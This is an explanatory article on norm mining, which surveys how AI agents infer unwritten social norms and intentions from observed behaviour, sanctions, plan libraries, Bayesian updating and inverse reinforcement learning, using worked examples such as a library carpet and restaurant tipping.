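# Norm mining: how AI systems can infer human norms and intentions from behaviour

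## What a norm is and what it means to infer one

Norm mining means inferring unstated rules from what people and other agents do, including how they react to one another. Researchers also call it norm identification or norm detection. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026), a review of the computer-science literature, uses the term for the automatic detection, extraction and validation of norms from behaviour, interaction, communication or regulatory texts.

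Researchers want AI systems to infer norms because a robot or software agent that joins a group meets many rules that nobody has written down. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as the social rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a community, from the ban on theft to how close one may stand to someone in conversation. Listing them all by hand looks hopeless, partly because so many apply only in particular settings. In initial research described in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), people named the prescriptions that applied to everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named belonged to one scene only. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home, where a new member of staff learns from colleagues' corrections and disapproval where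 to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. A care robot would be in the same position. This research usually studies such a newcomer, an agent that enters a group without knowing its norms.

### The carpet in the library

Suppose a new robot in a library has to carry returned books from the entrance to the desk, and the shortest way crosses a carpet. Over a morning, its cameras record dozens of visitors making the same trip, and all of them walk round the carpet. There is no sign about the carpet, and at least four explanations fit the visitors' behaviour.

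| Explanation | Why people stay off the carpet | What further observation would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical obstacle | The floor beneath is loose, or the pile catches shoes and wheels | People who try to cross stumble, slow down or turn back |
| Personal taste | Visitors happen to like the walk along the windows | Routes vary from person to person, and a visitor in a hurry cuts across |
| Habit | Regulars repeat a route from the days when a display stood there | First-time visitors walk straight over and nobody minds |
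| Norm | Visitors regard crossing as something one does not do | People go round even when late and heavily loaded, and anyone who crosses gets a frown or a word from the librarian |

All four produce the same regularity, a pattern in behaviour that may or may not be due to a norm. A norm is a group's shared standard for what behaviour is acceptable, and members usually enforce it by reacting to violations. A sanction is any such reaction that penalises the violator or expresses disapproval, from a rebuke to exclusion. A preference is what an individual would choose for his or her own sake, and an intention is the aim an individual pursues with an action or plan, in this case getting a book to the desk.

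To distinguish norms from other regularities, Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do something, or not to do it, in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand this of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't demand that others do the same, so this is a widespread preference. They do demand that others queue for the coffee, so queuing is a norm. Walking upright has even less to do with norms, since humans do it because their anatomy makes it convenient.

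A robot that confuses the physical explanation with the norm will wrongly conclude that it may cross the carpet once it finds that its wheels can roll over it. Li and colleagues build this distinction between what is possible and what is permitted into their test environment, a simulated community with a hidden norm. A forbidden move is still possible there, and the sanction comes only afterwards.

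As Malle and colleagues point out, there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition, and a record of library visits doesn't show the many things that visitors refrain from doing. The carpet is a favourable case because the robot knows where the visitors are going and can work out that the shortest route crosses it. The evidence for a norm is that they take a longer route instead. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) likewise infer norms from apparent violations of self-interest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes identifying norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This is a good first filter, but habits would pass it too, and it works only as well as the learner's estimate of what the individuals want. An observer who wrongly believed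 that the visitors had come to look out of the windows would not recognise their route as a detour.

Norms include prohibitions, which forbid something, obligations, which require something, and permissions, which allow something. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define the first two precisely. A prohibition specifies a set of actions and an effect, and an agent violates it whenever one of those actions causes that effect, such as stepping onto a square that has apples and is in someone else's territory. An obligation specifies a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, once a river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 time steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that the distinction is not fundamental, since negating the effect turns one type into the other. It still matters to an observer, because violating a prohibition is an event with a place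 and a time, whereas violating an obligation, such as a duty to put a book back after reading, means that something fails to happen.

The robot also can't get far by asking what harm the crossing would do. The carpet rule may be what the literature calls a silly rule, an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) counts dress codes and greeting rituals among these rules, and notes that communities still enforce them vigorously.

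### What people do, expect and approve of

A learner that watches behaviour sees what people do, but not what they expect of one another or what they privately approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's terms for these beliefs. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough others behave in a certain way, a normative expectation is a belief that enough others think one ought to behave that way, and a personal normative belief is one's own opinion of what ought to be done. On this account, people follow a social norm because they hold both kinds of expectation and prefer to conform when they hold them. Tooth-brushing does not count as a social norm, however many people do it, because no one's brushing depends on expecting others to brush.

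The three do not always occur together. The encyclopedia entry cites a 1972 survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, every visitor to the library may privately find the carpet rule absurd and still go round, because each believes that the others would object. A robot would conclude that a norm exists if it watched the visitors, but that none exists if it interviewed each of them about their own opinion.

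Which robot is right depends on the theory of norms. On Bicchieri's account, the carpet rule is a norm because the expectations are in place. The philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood require that a significant proportion of the group actually hold attitudes in support of the principle, and that a significant proportion know this. The rule seems to fail the first of these conditions. Bicchieri's account is more useful for a robot meant to avoid giving offence, because expectations cause both the detours and the frowns. Private opinions matter much more if the robot's designers want to know what the community would endorse on reflection.

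A norm can also shape behaviour without being visible in it. The same encyclopedia entry recounts a study of the Ik, a people who were starving at the time. They hunted alone and deliberately avoided receiving gifts so that norms of sharing and reciprocity would never apply. A log of their actions would show hardly any sharing, even though those norms were the best explanation of what they did.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions are part of the definition of a norm. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, says social scientists commonly understand a norm as concerning behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of and enforces with sanctions. She counts praise and status as positive sanctions, alongside negative ones such as shaming, ridicule and ostracism; computational studies mostly use the word for the negative kind. Malle and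 colleagues object that a community could uphold a norm without ever having needed to sanction anyone, and that it would still be a norm. They seem right about the concept, but such a community would be one of the worst places for a learner to start, because it would never observe a sanction, which is the clearest evidence of a norm.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes conventions from social norms by the absence of any expectation of sanctions. Bicchieri explains this absence by the fact that in a convention the interests of the individual and the group coincide. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands causes confusion and looks odd, but the loss is his own, so the others have no reason to punish him. Yet greeting rituals also appear on Wynn and colleagues' list of arbitrary rules that groups enforce. A newcomer therefore can't tell from a rule's content whether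 it is a convention or a social norm, and has to find out whether anyone reacts when it is broken.

Sanctions can be hard to interpret. Wynn and colleagues stress that people mostly use signals that carry little information, such as silence, avoidance or the withdrawal of cooperation, and that these signals often don't show which rule somebody has broken. If the librarian turns away from a visitor who has just crossed the carpet while talking on the phone, the robot must decide whether this was a sanction and, if so, whether it was for crossing the carpet or for the phone call. A learner that skips this step may copy everything the group does. Agents built on language models did this in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, reproducing a community's meaningless quirks along with the one rule its members enforced.

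### The inference problem in four parts

Most of the methods use the same few terms. A state is a snapshot of the situation, such as where the visitors, the desk and the carpet are. An action is a move somebody can make in that state, such as a step to the left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes or actions that the modeller assumes an agent is trying to maximise. It might give 10 points for reaching the desk and minus 1 for every step. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one visitor's walk to the desk, from which a learner infers something about the person who acted.

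Norms fit into this vocabulary easily. For Li and colleagues, each norm assigns a 1 to every permissible move and a 0 to every other, and the public sanction is 1 minus that number. The newcomer's reward is then

reward = task reward − λ × sanction,

where λ is a positive number that fixes how much a sanction hurts. The norm has no influence on which state follows which action. A learner could therefore map the physics of the room completely and still know nothing about the norm.

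Inferring a norm then requires four things:

1. Observations. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the costs and benefits that behaviour has for the person and for others, and expressions of approval or disapproval.
2. A hypothesis space, the set of candidate norms that the learner can consider. If the true rule is "no wheels on the carpet before noon" and the space contains only rules about places, no amount of watching will produce the right answer.
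3. A behaviour model, the assumption about how people act if a given norm or aim holds. It turns observations into evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that everyone else plans sensibly, complies with the norms and already knows them with certainty, and they concede that this may not be accurate.
4. A procedure that scores the candidates. Some procedures only count, and accept a behaviour as a potential norm once it has occurred more often than some threshold. Others compute probabilities.

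Procedures of the probabilistic kind rest on Bayes' rule, which takes one line:

P(norm | observations) ∝ P(observations | norm) × P(norm).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the norm before the learner has seen anything. The factor before it comes from the behaviour model. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 across the candidate norms gives the posterior.

In an example with invented numbers, the library robot starts by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25%. Under its behaviour model, the chance that a visitor goes round the carpet is 99% if there is an obstacle, 95% if there is a norm, 95% if it is a habit and 80% if it is a matter of taste. After ten visitors have all gone round, the probability of an obstacle is about 41%, norm and habit are at 27% each, and taste is at 5%. The probability of a norm has barely changed, and the detours cannot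 distinguish a norm from a habit because the model predicts the same behaviour under both.

Now an eleventh visitor crosses and the librarian shakes her head. If the robot expects a visible reaction to 60% of crossings under a norm, and to 2% under any other explanation, the probability of the norm rises to about 94%, which ten detours could not achieve. Had the visitor crossed without any reaction, it would have fallen to about 17%, and habit would have been the most probable explanation at 41%. That second result depends heavily on the 60%. If the librarian usually shows disapproval through a silence that the robot cannot detect, a crossing without a visible reaction is much weaker evidence against the norm. The behaviour model therefore has to cover how people sanction as well as how they walk.

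Methods of norm mining differ mainly in what they use for each of the four parts. The early mining algorithms search event records for what tends to precede a sanction. Inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations, and its candidates are reward functions. A language model gets its candidates and its assumptions about people largely from training, and no one has written them out.

### Origins of the term

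Research on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact, long assumed that a designer or an institution supplied the norms, and focused on compliance and enforcement. Around 2010 a few groups began to ask how an agent that joins a society could identify its norms by watching. *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012) uses the phrase "norms mining" and describes a "visitor agent" that looks for the norms of a local community. The agent draws on the system's log file, its interactions with local agents and its observations of their behaviour, using whichever of these sources the host's security rules allow. A companion paper from the same year, *The semantics of norms mining in multi-agent systems*, defines the entities and processes involved.

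The field has stayed small. Alcaraz and colleagues collected 80 papers and kept 35, published between 2009 and 2024. They count about three a year from 2014 to 2018 and one or two a year since, and they conclude that the community is losing interest. But they searched for phrases such as "norm mining" and "norm discovery" and left out preprints, so they could easily have missed work on the same problem under another name.

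Much of that other work comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values, where some researchers now propose norms as the target. This work started with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour and which its proponents offered as a way to align machines with human values. It focused on what the individual demonstrator wants. Malle and colleagues saw that this makes norms difficult to infer, because without further enrichment the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the person performing them from actions that benefit the community. In the library, a reward function that gives the carpet a low score would reproduce every detour equally well whether the visitors disliked the carpet or respected a rule about it.

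## Finding norms in records of actions, plans and sanctions

The librarian's frown is the best sign that visitors avoid the carpet because of a rule. The earliest norm-mining algorithms start from such reactions and work backwards to the behaviour that provoked them. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (2010), by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, describes a software agent that does this. It stores everything it sees other agents do, keeps a separate list of signals such as yelling or head-shaking, and searches its memory for a norm that would explain those signals. If it later finds no further evidence of sanctions, it deletes the norm.

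Prohibitions are the easier target for this approach, because the offending action is usually in the record, shortly before the sanction.

### Obligations: the missing tip

The same researchers' Obligation Norm Inference algorithm, also from 2010, deals with the harder case. Their example is a restaurant where waiters expect a tip. When a waiter shouts at a customer who left none, the record shows that the customer ordered, ate, paid and departed. Customers who caused no offence did all of these things too. The algorithm therefore compares visits that ended in a sanction with visits that did not, and looks for an action that only the second group contains. It takes six steps:

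1. Record the events. The observer notes who did what to whom and in which order, for example that customer A paid waiter W. It keeps a limited history, such as the last 20 events.
2. Pick out the sanctions. The observer can already recognise yelling and shaming as sanctions. The algorithm does not have to work this out.
3. Cut the record into episodes. Each episode contains the dealings between one pair of agents, such as a customer and a waiter. For a sanction, the observer looks back over a fixed window, for instance the three events before it. Episodes with a sanction go into one list and all others into a second list.
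4. Find what the sanctioned episodes have in common. This step uses association rule mining, the technique by which a shop might discover that most customers who buy nappies also buy beer. The algorithm keeps every sequence of events that appears in at least a certain share of the sanctioned episodes. In the researchers' example, a threshold of 100% leaves "pay", "depart" and "pay, depart".
5. Find what the unsanctioned episodes add. The algorithm takes a sequence such as "pay, depart" and collects the unsanctioned episodes that contain it, even with other events in between. If "pay, tip, depart" turns up in a large enough share of these, a duty to tip after paying becomes a candidate norm. A second threshold fixes that share.
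6. Ask somebody. The observer puts its best candidate to another agent nearby and adopts the norm if the answer is yes. Otherwise it moves on to the next candidate.

Mining alone often can't determine exactly what the norm is, so the last step is needed. In the worked example, "pay, tip, depart" and "eat, pay, tip, depart" both appear in every relevant episode, so the record doesn't show whether the duty to tip depends on having eaten.

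The newcomer doesn't ask for a list of the norms when it arrives because, the researchers argue, the list would be long and mostly irrelevant, and an agent with its own shortlist is harder to mislead. An informant could still lie about an item on the shortlist, so the researchers suggest asking several agents or breaking the suspected norm to see what happens. Breaking a norm does no harm in a simulated restaurant, but it would be hard to justify letting a care robot test norms this way on residents.

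The researchers tested the algorithm on 50 simulated agents: 25 customers who tip, 21 who don't and 4 waiters who sanction some of the non-tippers. With a window of one event, the algorithm found tipping as the only candidate in 5% of attempts, as one of several candidates in 65%, and not at all in 30%. Tipping was the only candidate in 55% of attempts with a window of three events and in 85% with a window of five. A window of ten did no better, because at most five events can come before a sanction in the simulated restaurant. The designers knew that limit, but a newcomer to a real restaurant would not, and too long a window there would presumably include many irrelevant events.

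The thresholds involve a similar choice. When the researchers set both to 100%, they got 9 candidate norms, and with both at 50% they got 57. The agent may have to ask another agent about each one. An agent can also adjust its settings as it goes. One that remembered only five events needed 99 attempts to find the tipping norm, but 28 when it could lengthen its memory after each failure.

In another experiment, the waiters stopped sanctioning between steps 300 and 600 of the simulation. The agents, which rechecked their norms every 50 steps, began to drop the tipping norm around step 400, and by step 500 none had it. After the sanctions resumed, the agents recovered the norm, and all had it again by step 850. The researchers present this as successful tracking of a changing norm. But some customers in the simulation are programmed to tip, so presumably half the agents were still tipping when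 every observer concluded that there was no tipping norm. If a norm can exist without sanctions, as Malle and colleagues maintain, the observers may have been wrong.

### Prohibitions: litter in the park

The group's method for prohibitions, set out in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, treats any sequence that appears often enough before sanctions as a candidate prohibition. It does not compare these sequences with unsanctioned episodes.

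In the manuscript's example, an observer in a park has recorded ten sanctions and the three actions that preceded each one. The possible actions are eating, littering and moving. The algorithm keeps only sequences that appear in at least 50% of these episodes, and it starts with single actions. Eating and littering each appear in all ten episodes, but moving appears in only four, so the algorithm discards it. It then pairs the remaining actions. Eating followed directly by littering appears in all ten episodes and littering followed by eating appears in five, so it keeps both pairs. It discards eating twice in a row, which appears once, and littering twice in a row, which never appears. The sequences of three all fall below the threshold. Discarding rare actions early keeps the search small, because a sequence can't be more frequent than its parts.

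The algorithm considers repeated actions because a group may tolerate an action once and punish it the second time. In the manuscript's example, an auction house forbids anyone who has just won three items of one type from bidding for a fourth. The researchers built on WINEPI, the standard mining routine, which doesn't generate such repetitions, so they added them.

At the end, the observer suspects eating as strongly as littering, because people in this park litter after they have eaten, so eating comes before every sanction for littering. Even a threshold of 100% leaves eating, littering, and eating followed by littering as candidates, so the observer again has to ask someone.

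The main simulation had 100 agents: 50 who never litter, 46 who do and 4 who punish littering. In a sample run where agents could check candidate norms only with the punishers, every agent had identified the norm by step 91. When they could check with any agent that already had the norm, every agent had identified it by step 7. Much of the speed therefore comes from agents confirming norms for each other, which could spread a mistaken norm just as quickly. The simulation didn't test this because its agents answered honestly.

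The researchers also divided the space into four separate parks and let agents move between them. After the punishers left one park, around step 460, its norms against littering and eating disappeared within about 100 steps. When agents remembered the norms of parks they had visited before, on average 77% of the agents in a park knew its norm, compared with 47% when they didn't.

### Support and confidence

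Two standard measures from association rule mining help explain why eating looked so suspicious. Suppose a newcomer has a record of 20 visits to a restaurant. All 20 customers paid. Fourteen also tipped, and none of them was sanctioned. Six did not tip, and the waiter shouted at five of them.

The rule under examination is "no tip → sanction". Its support is the share of all visits in which both parts occur:

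support = 5 / 20 = 25%.

Its confidence is the share of visits without a tip that ended in a sanction:

confidence = 5 / 6 ≈ 83%.

Only 25% of all visits ended in a sanction, so a sanction was more than three times as likely on visits without a tip. For "pay → sanction", the support is also 25%, but the confidence is 5/20, or 25%. This is the same as the rate for all visits, so paying doesn't help to predict a sanction.

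The prohibition algorithm instead calculates the share of sanctioned episodes that contain the action. By that measure, paying scores 5 out of 5, the same as leaving no tip. The same thing happened with eating in the park. Confidence would have separated eating from littering if enough people had eaten and taken their rubbish home.

The obligation algorithm does use the unsanctioned visits. The invented record has 15 of them. All contain "pay, depart", and 14 (93%) also contain a tip. If the second threshold is 100%, the algorithm misses the norm because one waiter didn't sanction a customer who left without tipping. The researchers used 80% in one experiment, which would have been low enough to find the norm here. The best threshold depends on how consistently a restaurant's waiters sanction violations, which a newcomer doesn't know.

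### When almost everyone complies

If all 20 customers tip, the rule "no tip → sanction" has zero support, and its confidence is 0/0, which is undefined. The obligation algorithm has no sanctioned episodes to start from, and the prohibition algorithm fails for the same reason in a park where nobody litters.

A few violations give a newcomer little evidence of the norm. Suppose that 1% of customers leave no tip and that waiters still sanction five out of six of them. A newcomer who watches 20 visits has about an 85% chance of seeing no sanction. A newcomer who already knows the norm is likely to delete it at the next check.

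*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges that sanctions may be absent either because the punishers have gone or because everyone has internalised the norm. The algorithm treats both cases alike. An agent that wrongly deletes a norm may be sanctioned and can then relearn it. Relearning this way is tolerable for a norm against littering, but it would be a poor way to maintain a norm whose violation injures someone. Such norms are probably among those that people break least often.

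If people in a community rarely break its norms, a learner has to infer those norms from compliance. To infer prohibitions this way, it needs some idea of what people could have done but didn't.

### Plans that nobody uses

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method, presented at a workshop in 2013, that gets this idea from a plan library. The library contains known ways to achieve each goal and breaks large tasks into smaller ones. For instance, a trip from Aberdeen to Paris might consist of a flight to a connecting airport and a second flight from there. The method assumes that everyone in the society shares the library and that the newcomer knows it too.

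In the library with the carpet, suppose there are three ways to get from the entrance to the desk: across the carpet, along the windows and through the reading room. A visitor comes in and walks along the windows. The learner first works out which plan she is following, by matching her actions to the plan library much as a parser matches a sentence to a grammar. It then draws two kinds of conclusion:

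- Everything she did is permitted, since the basic version assumes that nobody violates a norm. It may also be obligatory.
- Everything that she would have done under the other plans, but didn't do, may be prohibited.

After this visitor, the carpet and the reading room are both possible prohibitions, and passing the windows is a possible duty. The next visitor goes through the reading room, which rules out both the prohibition on that room and the duty to pass the windows. If the learner watches enough people use these two routes, the carpet is the only place left on the list of possible prohibitions.

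The inferred norms can also be specific to a task. Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a ban on passing through London while travelling somewhere. The learner represents it as a prohibition on being in London during a travel task, so it doesn't apply to being in London at other times.

In the basic version, a single careless visitor who crosses the carpet permanently removes the prohibition on crossing it. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts, for each possible prohibition, how often people passed up a plan containing the action and how often they performed the action. The prohibition stays on the list if nobody has ever performed the action, or if the first count divided by the second exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, crossing the carpet would still count as prohibited if people avoided it 30 times and crossed it twice, because 30/2 is 15.

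The method is worse at identifying obligations, because the published pseudocode never adds to the count against one, so every step that anyone takes remains a possible obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi note that the number of potential obligations grows with the amount of data. They suggest that the surplus might be false positives, or informal conventions that people follow because they have no alternative or because they benefit from doing so.

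There is little experimental evidence. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test, without giving figures, in which a new agent watched others drive around a simulated road network with rules such as bans on left turns or on entering certain areas. When all drivers complied, the method identified the prohibited and obligatory states and tasks, but it also produced many false obligations when only a few journeys were recorded. The test used a simpler version of the method that couldn't link norms to particular tasks.

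They acknowledge the more basic difficulty that some actions take more effort than others. If going through the reading room means climbing two flights of stairs, nobody will go that way, and the method will list it as prohibited. A shared habit would cause the same error. Sanctions help with this problem, so it makes sense to use both kinds of evidence.

### Comparing the odds of candidate norms

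Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), combine them. Savarimuthu and Oren are among the co-authors, so the paper joins the two earlier lines of work. It represents the world as a graph, in which each node is a state and each link an action that leads from one state to another. An observation is a path through the graph, with a mark wherever someone reacted with a sanction. The candidate norms take six forms:

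- visit node n at some point, or never visit it;
- after reaching node c, go to n next, or don't go there next;
- after reaching node c, get to n eventually, or never go there.

For each candidate N, the learner compares two hypotheses: that N is the norm, and that there are no norms at all. After an observation D it updates the odds between them:

odds(N | D) = odds(N) × P(D | N) / P(D | no norms).

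This is Bayes' rule in another form. Odds are convenient because the candidates don't exclude one another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 1. For example, if there are only two ways from a to d, one through b and one through c, a ban on going from a to b has the same effect as a duty to go from a to c. With odds, the learner can score each candidate against "no norms" without sorting out such overlaps.

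The learner multiplies the odds of a norm N by one ratio for the sanctions and another for the choice of path. In the experiments, there was a 99% chance that somebody noticed a violation, a 99% chance that a noticed violation led to a sanction, and a 1% chance at any step of a sanction unrelated to any norm. Sanctions therefore follow about 98% of violations and 1% of other steps. If a step would violate N, a sanction there multiplies the odds of N by about 98, and the absence of one divides them by about 50.

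For the path, the model assumes that people first decide whether to comply and then choose at random among the plans that remain. If c is the rate of compliance, then

P(path | N) = c × (share of compliant plans that contain the path) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that contain it).

The second term allows for occasional violations. Without it, one person crossing the carpet would reduce the probability of a carpet rule to zero.

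Two of the three routes to the desk avoid the carpet. If the carpet rule is in force and the compliance rate is 99%, the probability that a visitor takes a particular one of those two routes is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.498. Without norms it would be 1/3. Each detour around the carpet therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by about 1.5, and ten detours multiply them by about 56. The learner gains this evidence without seeing any sanctions, which the mining algorithms could not do.

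The assumed compliance rate, c, strongly affects how the learner interprets a violation, because the higher the rate, the more strongly a violation counts as evidence against the norm. If someone crosses the carpet, the path ratio is 1 − c, which is 0.01 when c is 99%. If the librarian reacts, the sanction ratio of 98 almost exactly cancels this, and the odds hardly change. If c is 70%, the path ratio is 0.3, and the same incident multiplies the odds by about 29.

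The comparison also leaves out habit and shared taste. Ten detours seem to provide strong evidence for a norm here only because the rival hypothesis is that visitors choose their routes at random. In the previous section's calculation, ten detours could not distinguish a norm from a habit. The model can give some plans more weight than others to reflect cost or preference, but Cranefield and colleagues used equal weights and left unequal ones to future work.

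### How well the three methods did

The researchers tested the method on a random graph with 35 nodes and a scenario with seven norms. The learner observed up to 100 paths and then acted on the norms with the highest odds, even if these were less probable than "no norms". Since different sets of norms can allow the same behaviour, the researchers scored plans instead of norms. Precision was the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of all compliant plans that the learner treated as allowed.

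They also compared the three methods in runs that included sanctions. The table gives average precision and recall after 20 observations, rounded to whole percentages.

| Probability of violation | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Mining of sanctions: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
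| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian method wins easily, but firm conclusions about its rivals would be premature.

Cranefield and colleagues concede that the real norms were written in their own method's language, which the other two methods can't fully express. They don't mention asking other agents in their account of the comparison, although the mining algorithms rely on this to weed out false candidate norms. They also gave plan recognition a threshold of 0.5, so an action counts as prohibited even if people perform it 60% of the time and avoid it 40% of the time, since 40/60 is more than 0.5. With that threshold, it is unsurprising that plan recognition inferred about 27 norms and rejected every legitimate plan.

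The mining method did worse as violations became more common, even though it learns from violations. It, too, inferred too many norms. At a violation rate of 1% it ended with about 8 norms, and at 60% or more it ended with about 17, and no plan could comply with all of them.

Although the Bayesian method led the comparison, its precision of around 60% means that roughly four in ten of the learner's plans still broke a norm. At a violation rate of 1%, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The extra observations mostly helped the learner find out which plans it did not need to avoid. The paper doesn't report how often a plan chosen at random would comply, so it is hard to tell how much of the 60% is due to learning.

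The effect of sanctions is not entirely clear either. In the paper's description of the experiment where 30% of the observed behaviour broke the norms, sanctions improved precision but lowered recall. The paper nevertheless concludes that they substantially improve recall.

### Limits that the methods share

In each method, the designer fixes the hypothesis space by hand. In the talk *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, Cranefield said the Bayesian method learns norms "from a prespecified language". The mining algorithms work with sequences of named events, so they can discover a duty to tip but not whether 10% is enough. In the graph with 35 nodes, there are already roughly 2,500 candidate rules that require visiting a node at some point or forbid it, with or without a condition. To include rules that depend on the time or the type of visitor,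 the designer would have to build these into the nodes, which multiplies the candidates.

Plan recognition and the Bayesian method also require knowing what people are trying to do and how they could do it. Cranefield and colleagues point out that this is sometimes public knowledge, as with bus routes and timetables. When it isn't, they suggest that the newcomer assume others are like itself. This assumption could seriously mislead a robot. One that can't climb stairs would leave them out of its plan library, and one that doesn't mind draughts would mistake people's avoidance of a cold corridor for a norm.

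All the methods that use sanctions assume that the learner can recognise them. The prohibition manuscript calls this a difficult problem and leaves it to another component. Its method also requires sanctions to be visible and prompt. A speeding ticket that arrives two days later falls outside the observer's memory, and a quiet loss of reputation leaves no event to record. The Bayesian method can handle some unrelated punishments, but it also assumes that the reaction comes immediately after the violation. These methods would fail when the sanctions are the silence and avoidance that Wynn and colleagues describe. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether agents built on language models do better.

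Finally, all the results come from simulations. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) noted that research into how norms are inferred remained scarce, apart from a few simulation-based studies. The simulations also favour the learners. Cranefield and colleagues generated their observations with the same procedure the learner assumes, in which an agent decides whether to comply and then picks a plan at random. This is a sensible way to check that the inference works when the behaviour model is correct. However, real library visitors have habits, tire of stairs and copy the person in front, and none of these experiments measured how the methods perform on such behaviour.

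## Inferring intentions and rewards from demonstrations

The Bayesian learner of Cranefield and colleagues assumes that people choose at random among the plans that the norms leave open. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that they choose what is best for them, or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that maximizes it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formally introduced the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from an observed policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the idea back to a question that Kalman raised in control theory in 1964 and to economists' attempts in the 1970s to determine utility functions from observed choices.

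In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. One is to imitate the demonstrator, in which case an incorrect reward function is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. The other is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Norm mining is closer to the second, because a robot that knows why visitors avoid the carpet can work out what to do when the furniture moves.

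### The noisily rational model

The simplest behaviour model is that people always take the best action. Under this model a single wrong turn would rule out the visitor's true reward function, so researchers often use a more forgiving one, which they call noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the value of the action, the total reward the person can expect if she takes it and then acts optimally. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for a little less, but the examples below ignore it. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option.

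Suppose it takes 6 steps to reach the library desk across the carpet and 9 steps along the windows. A visitor gets 10 points for reaching the desk and loses 1 for each step, so crossing the carpet is worth 4 and the window route is worth 1. To keep the sums short, we treat the trip as one choice between these two routes. The robot compares two candidate reward functions. In the first, visitors don't mind crossing the carpet. In the second, they lose an extra 6 points for crossing it, so that route is worth minus 2.

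| β | Share taking the window route if they don't mind the carpet | Share taking it if crossing costs 6 points | Factor by which one detour multiplies the odds of the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 20 |

When β is 0, people choose at random, so their detours provide no evidence. As β grows, the model approaches perfect optimality and each detour becomes stronger evidence. Ten detours at a β of 0.1 provide as much evidence as one detour at a β of 1.

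A real learner considers many reward functions. It can pick the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Or it can combine the demonstrations with prior knowledge to compute a probability distribution over reward functions, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007.

Picking the most probable explanation doesn't pin down the penalty when everyone complies. If all the visitors go round, a penalty of 10 fits better than a penalty of 6, and a penalty of 100 fits slightly better still. Perfect compliance shows that crossing is unattractive but not how unattractive, so only a prior stops the estimate from growing without limit. A few violations are enough to give a finite estimate without one. If one visitor in ten crosses and the learner takes the cost of a step as given, the best-fitting penalty is about 5.2 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.5.

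### Goals and standing rewards

The same formula can be used to infer either an intention, such as where a particular visitor is heading this morning, or a reward function that stays the same from one trip to the next. The reward function includes how much she dislikes walking and how much she minds the carpet.

Inferring an intention is usually the easier task, because there are few candidate goals and a few steps can be enough. Suppose a corridor forks, with the desk to the left and the café to the right, and a wrong turn adds two steps. If β is 1, a visitor heading for the desk turns left 88% of the time, and a visitor heading for the café does so 12% of the time. A robot that initially assigned the two goals equal probability would assign the desk a probability of 88% after observing one left turn.

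Inferring a standing reward function takes more data, preferably from trips with different goals, because the learner can identify what stays constant only when the goals vary. Inferring the goal and inferring the reward function also depend on each other. The robot can recognise a detour only in relation to the visitor's goal, but it can work out that goal from her first few steps only if it accounts for her avoiding carpets.

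Neither quantity is a norm, since a low score for the carpet records only that people avoid it.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell already recognised that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in the library earns zero points, then going round the carpet, crossing it and walking in circles are all optimal, so no behaviour could be evidence against this reward function.

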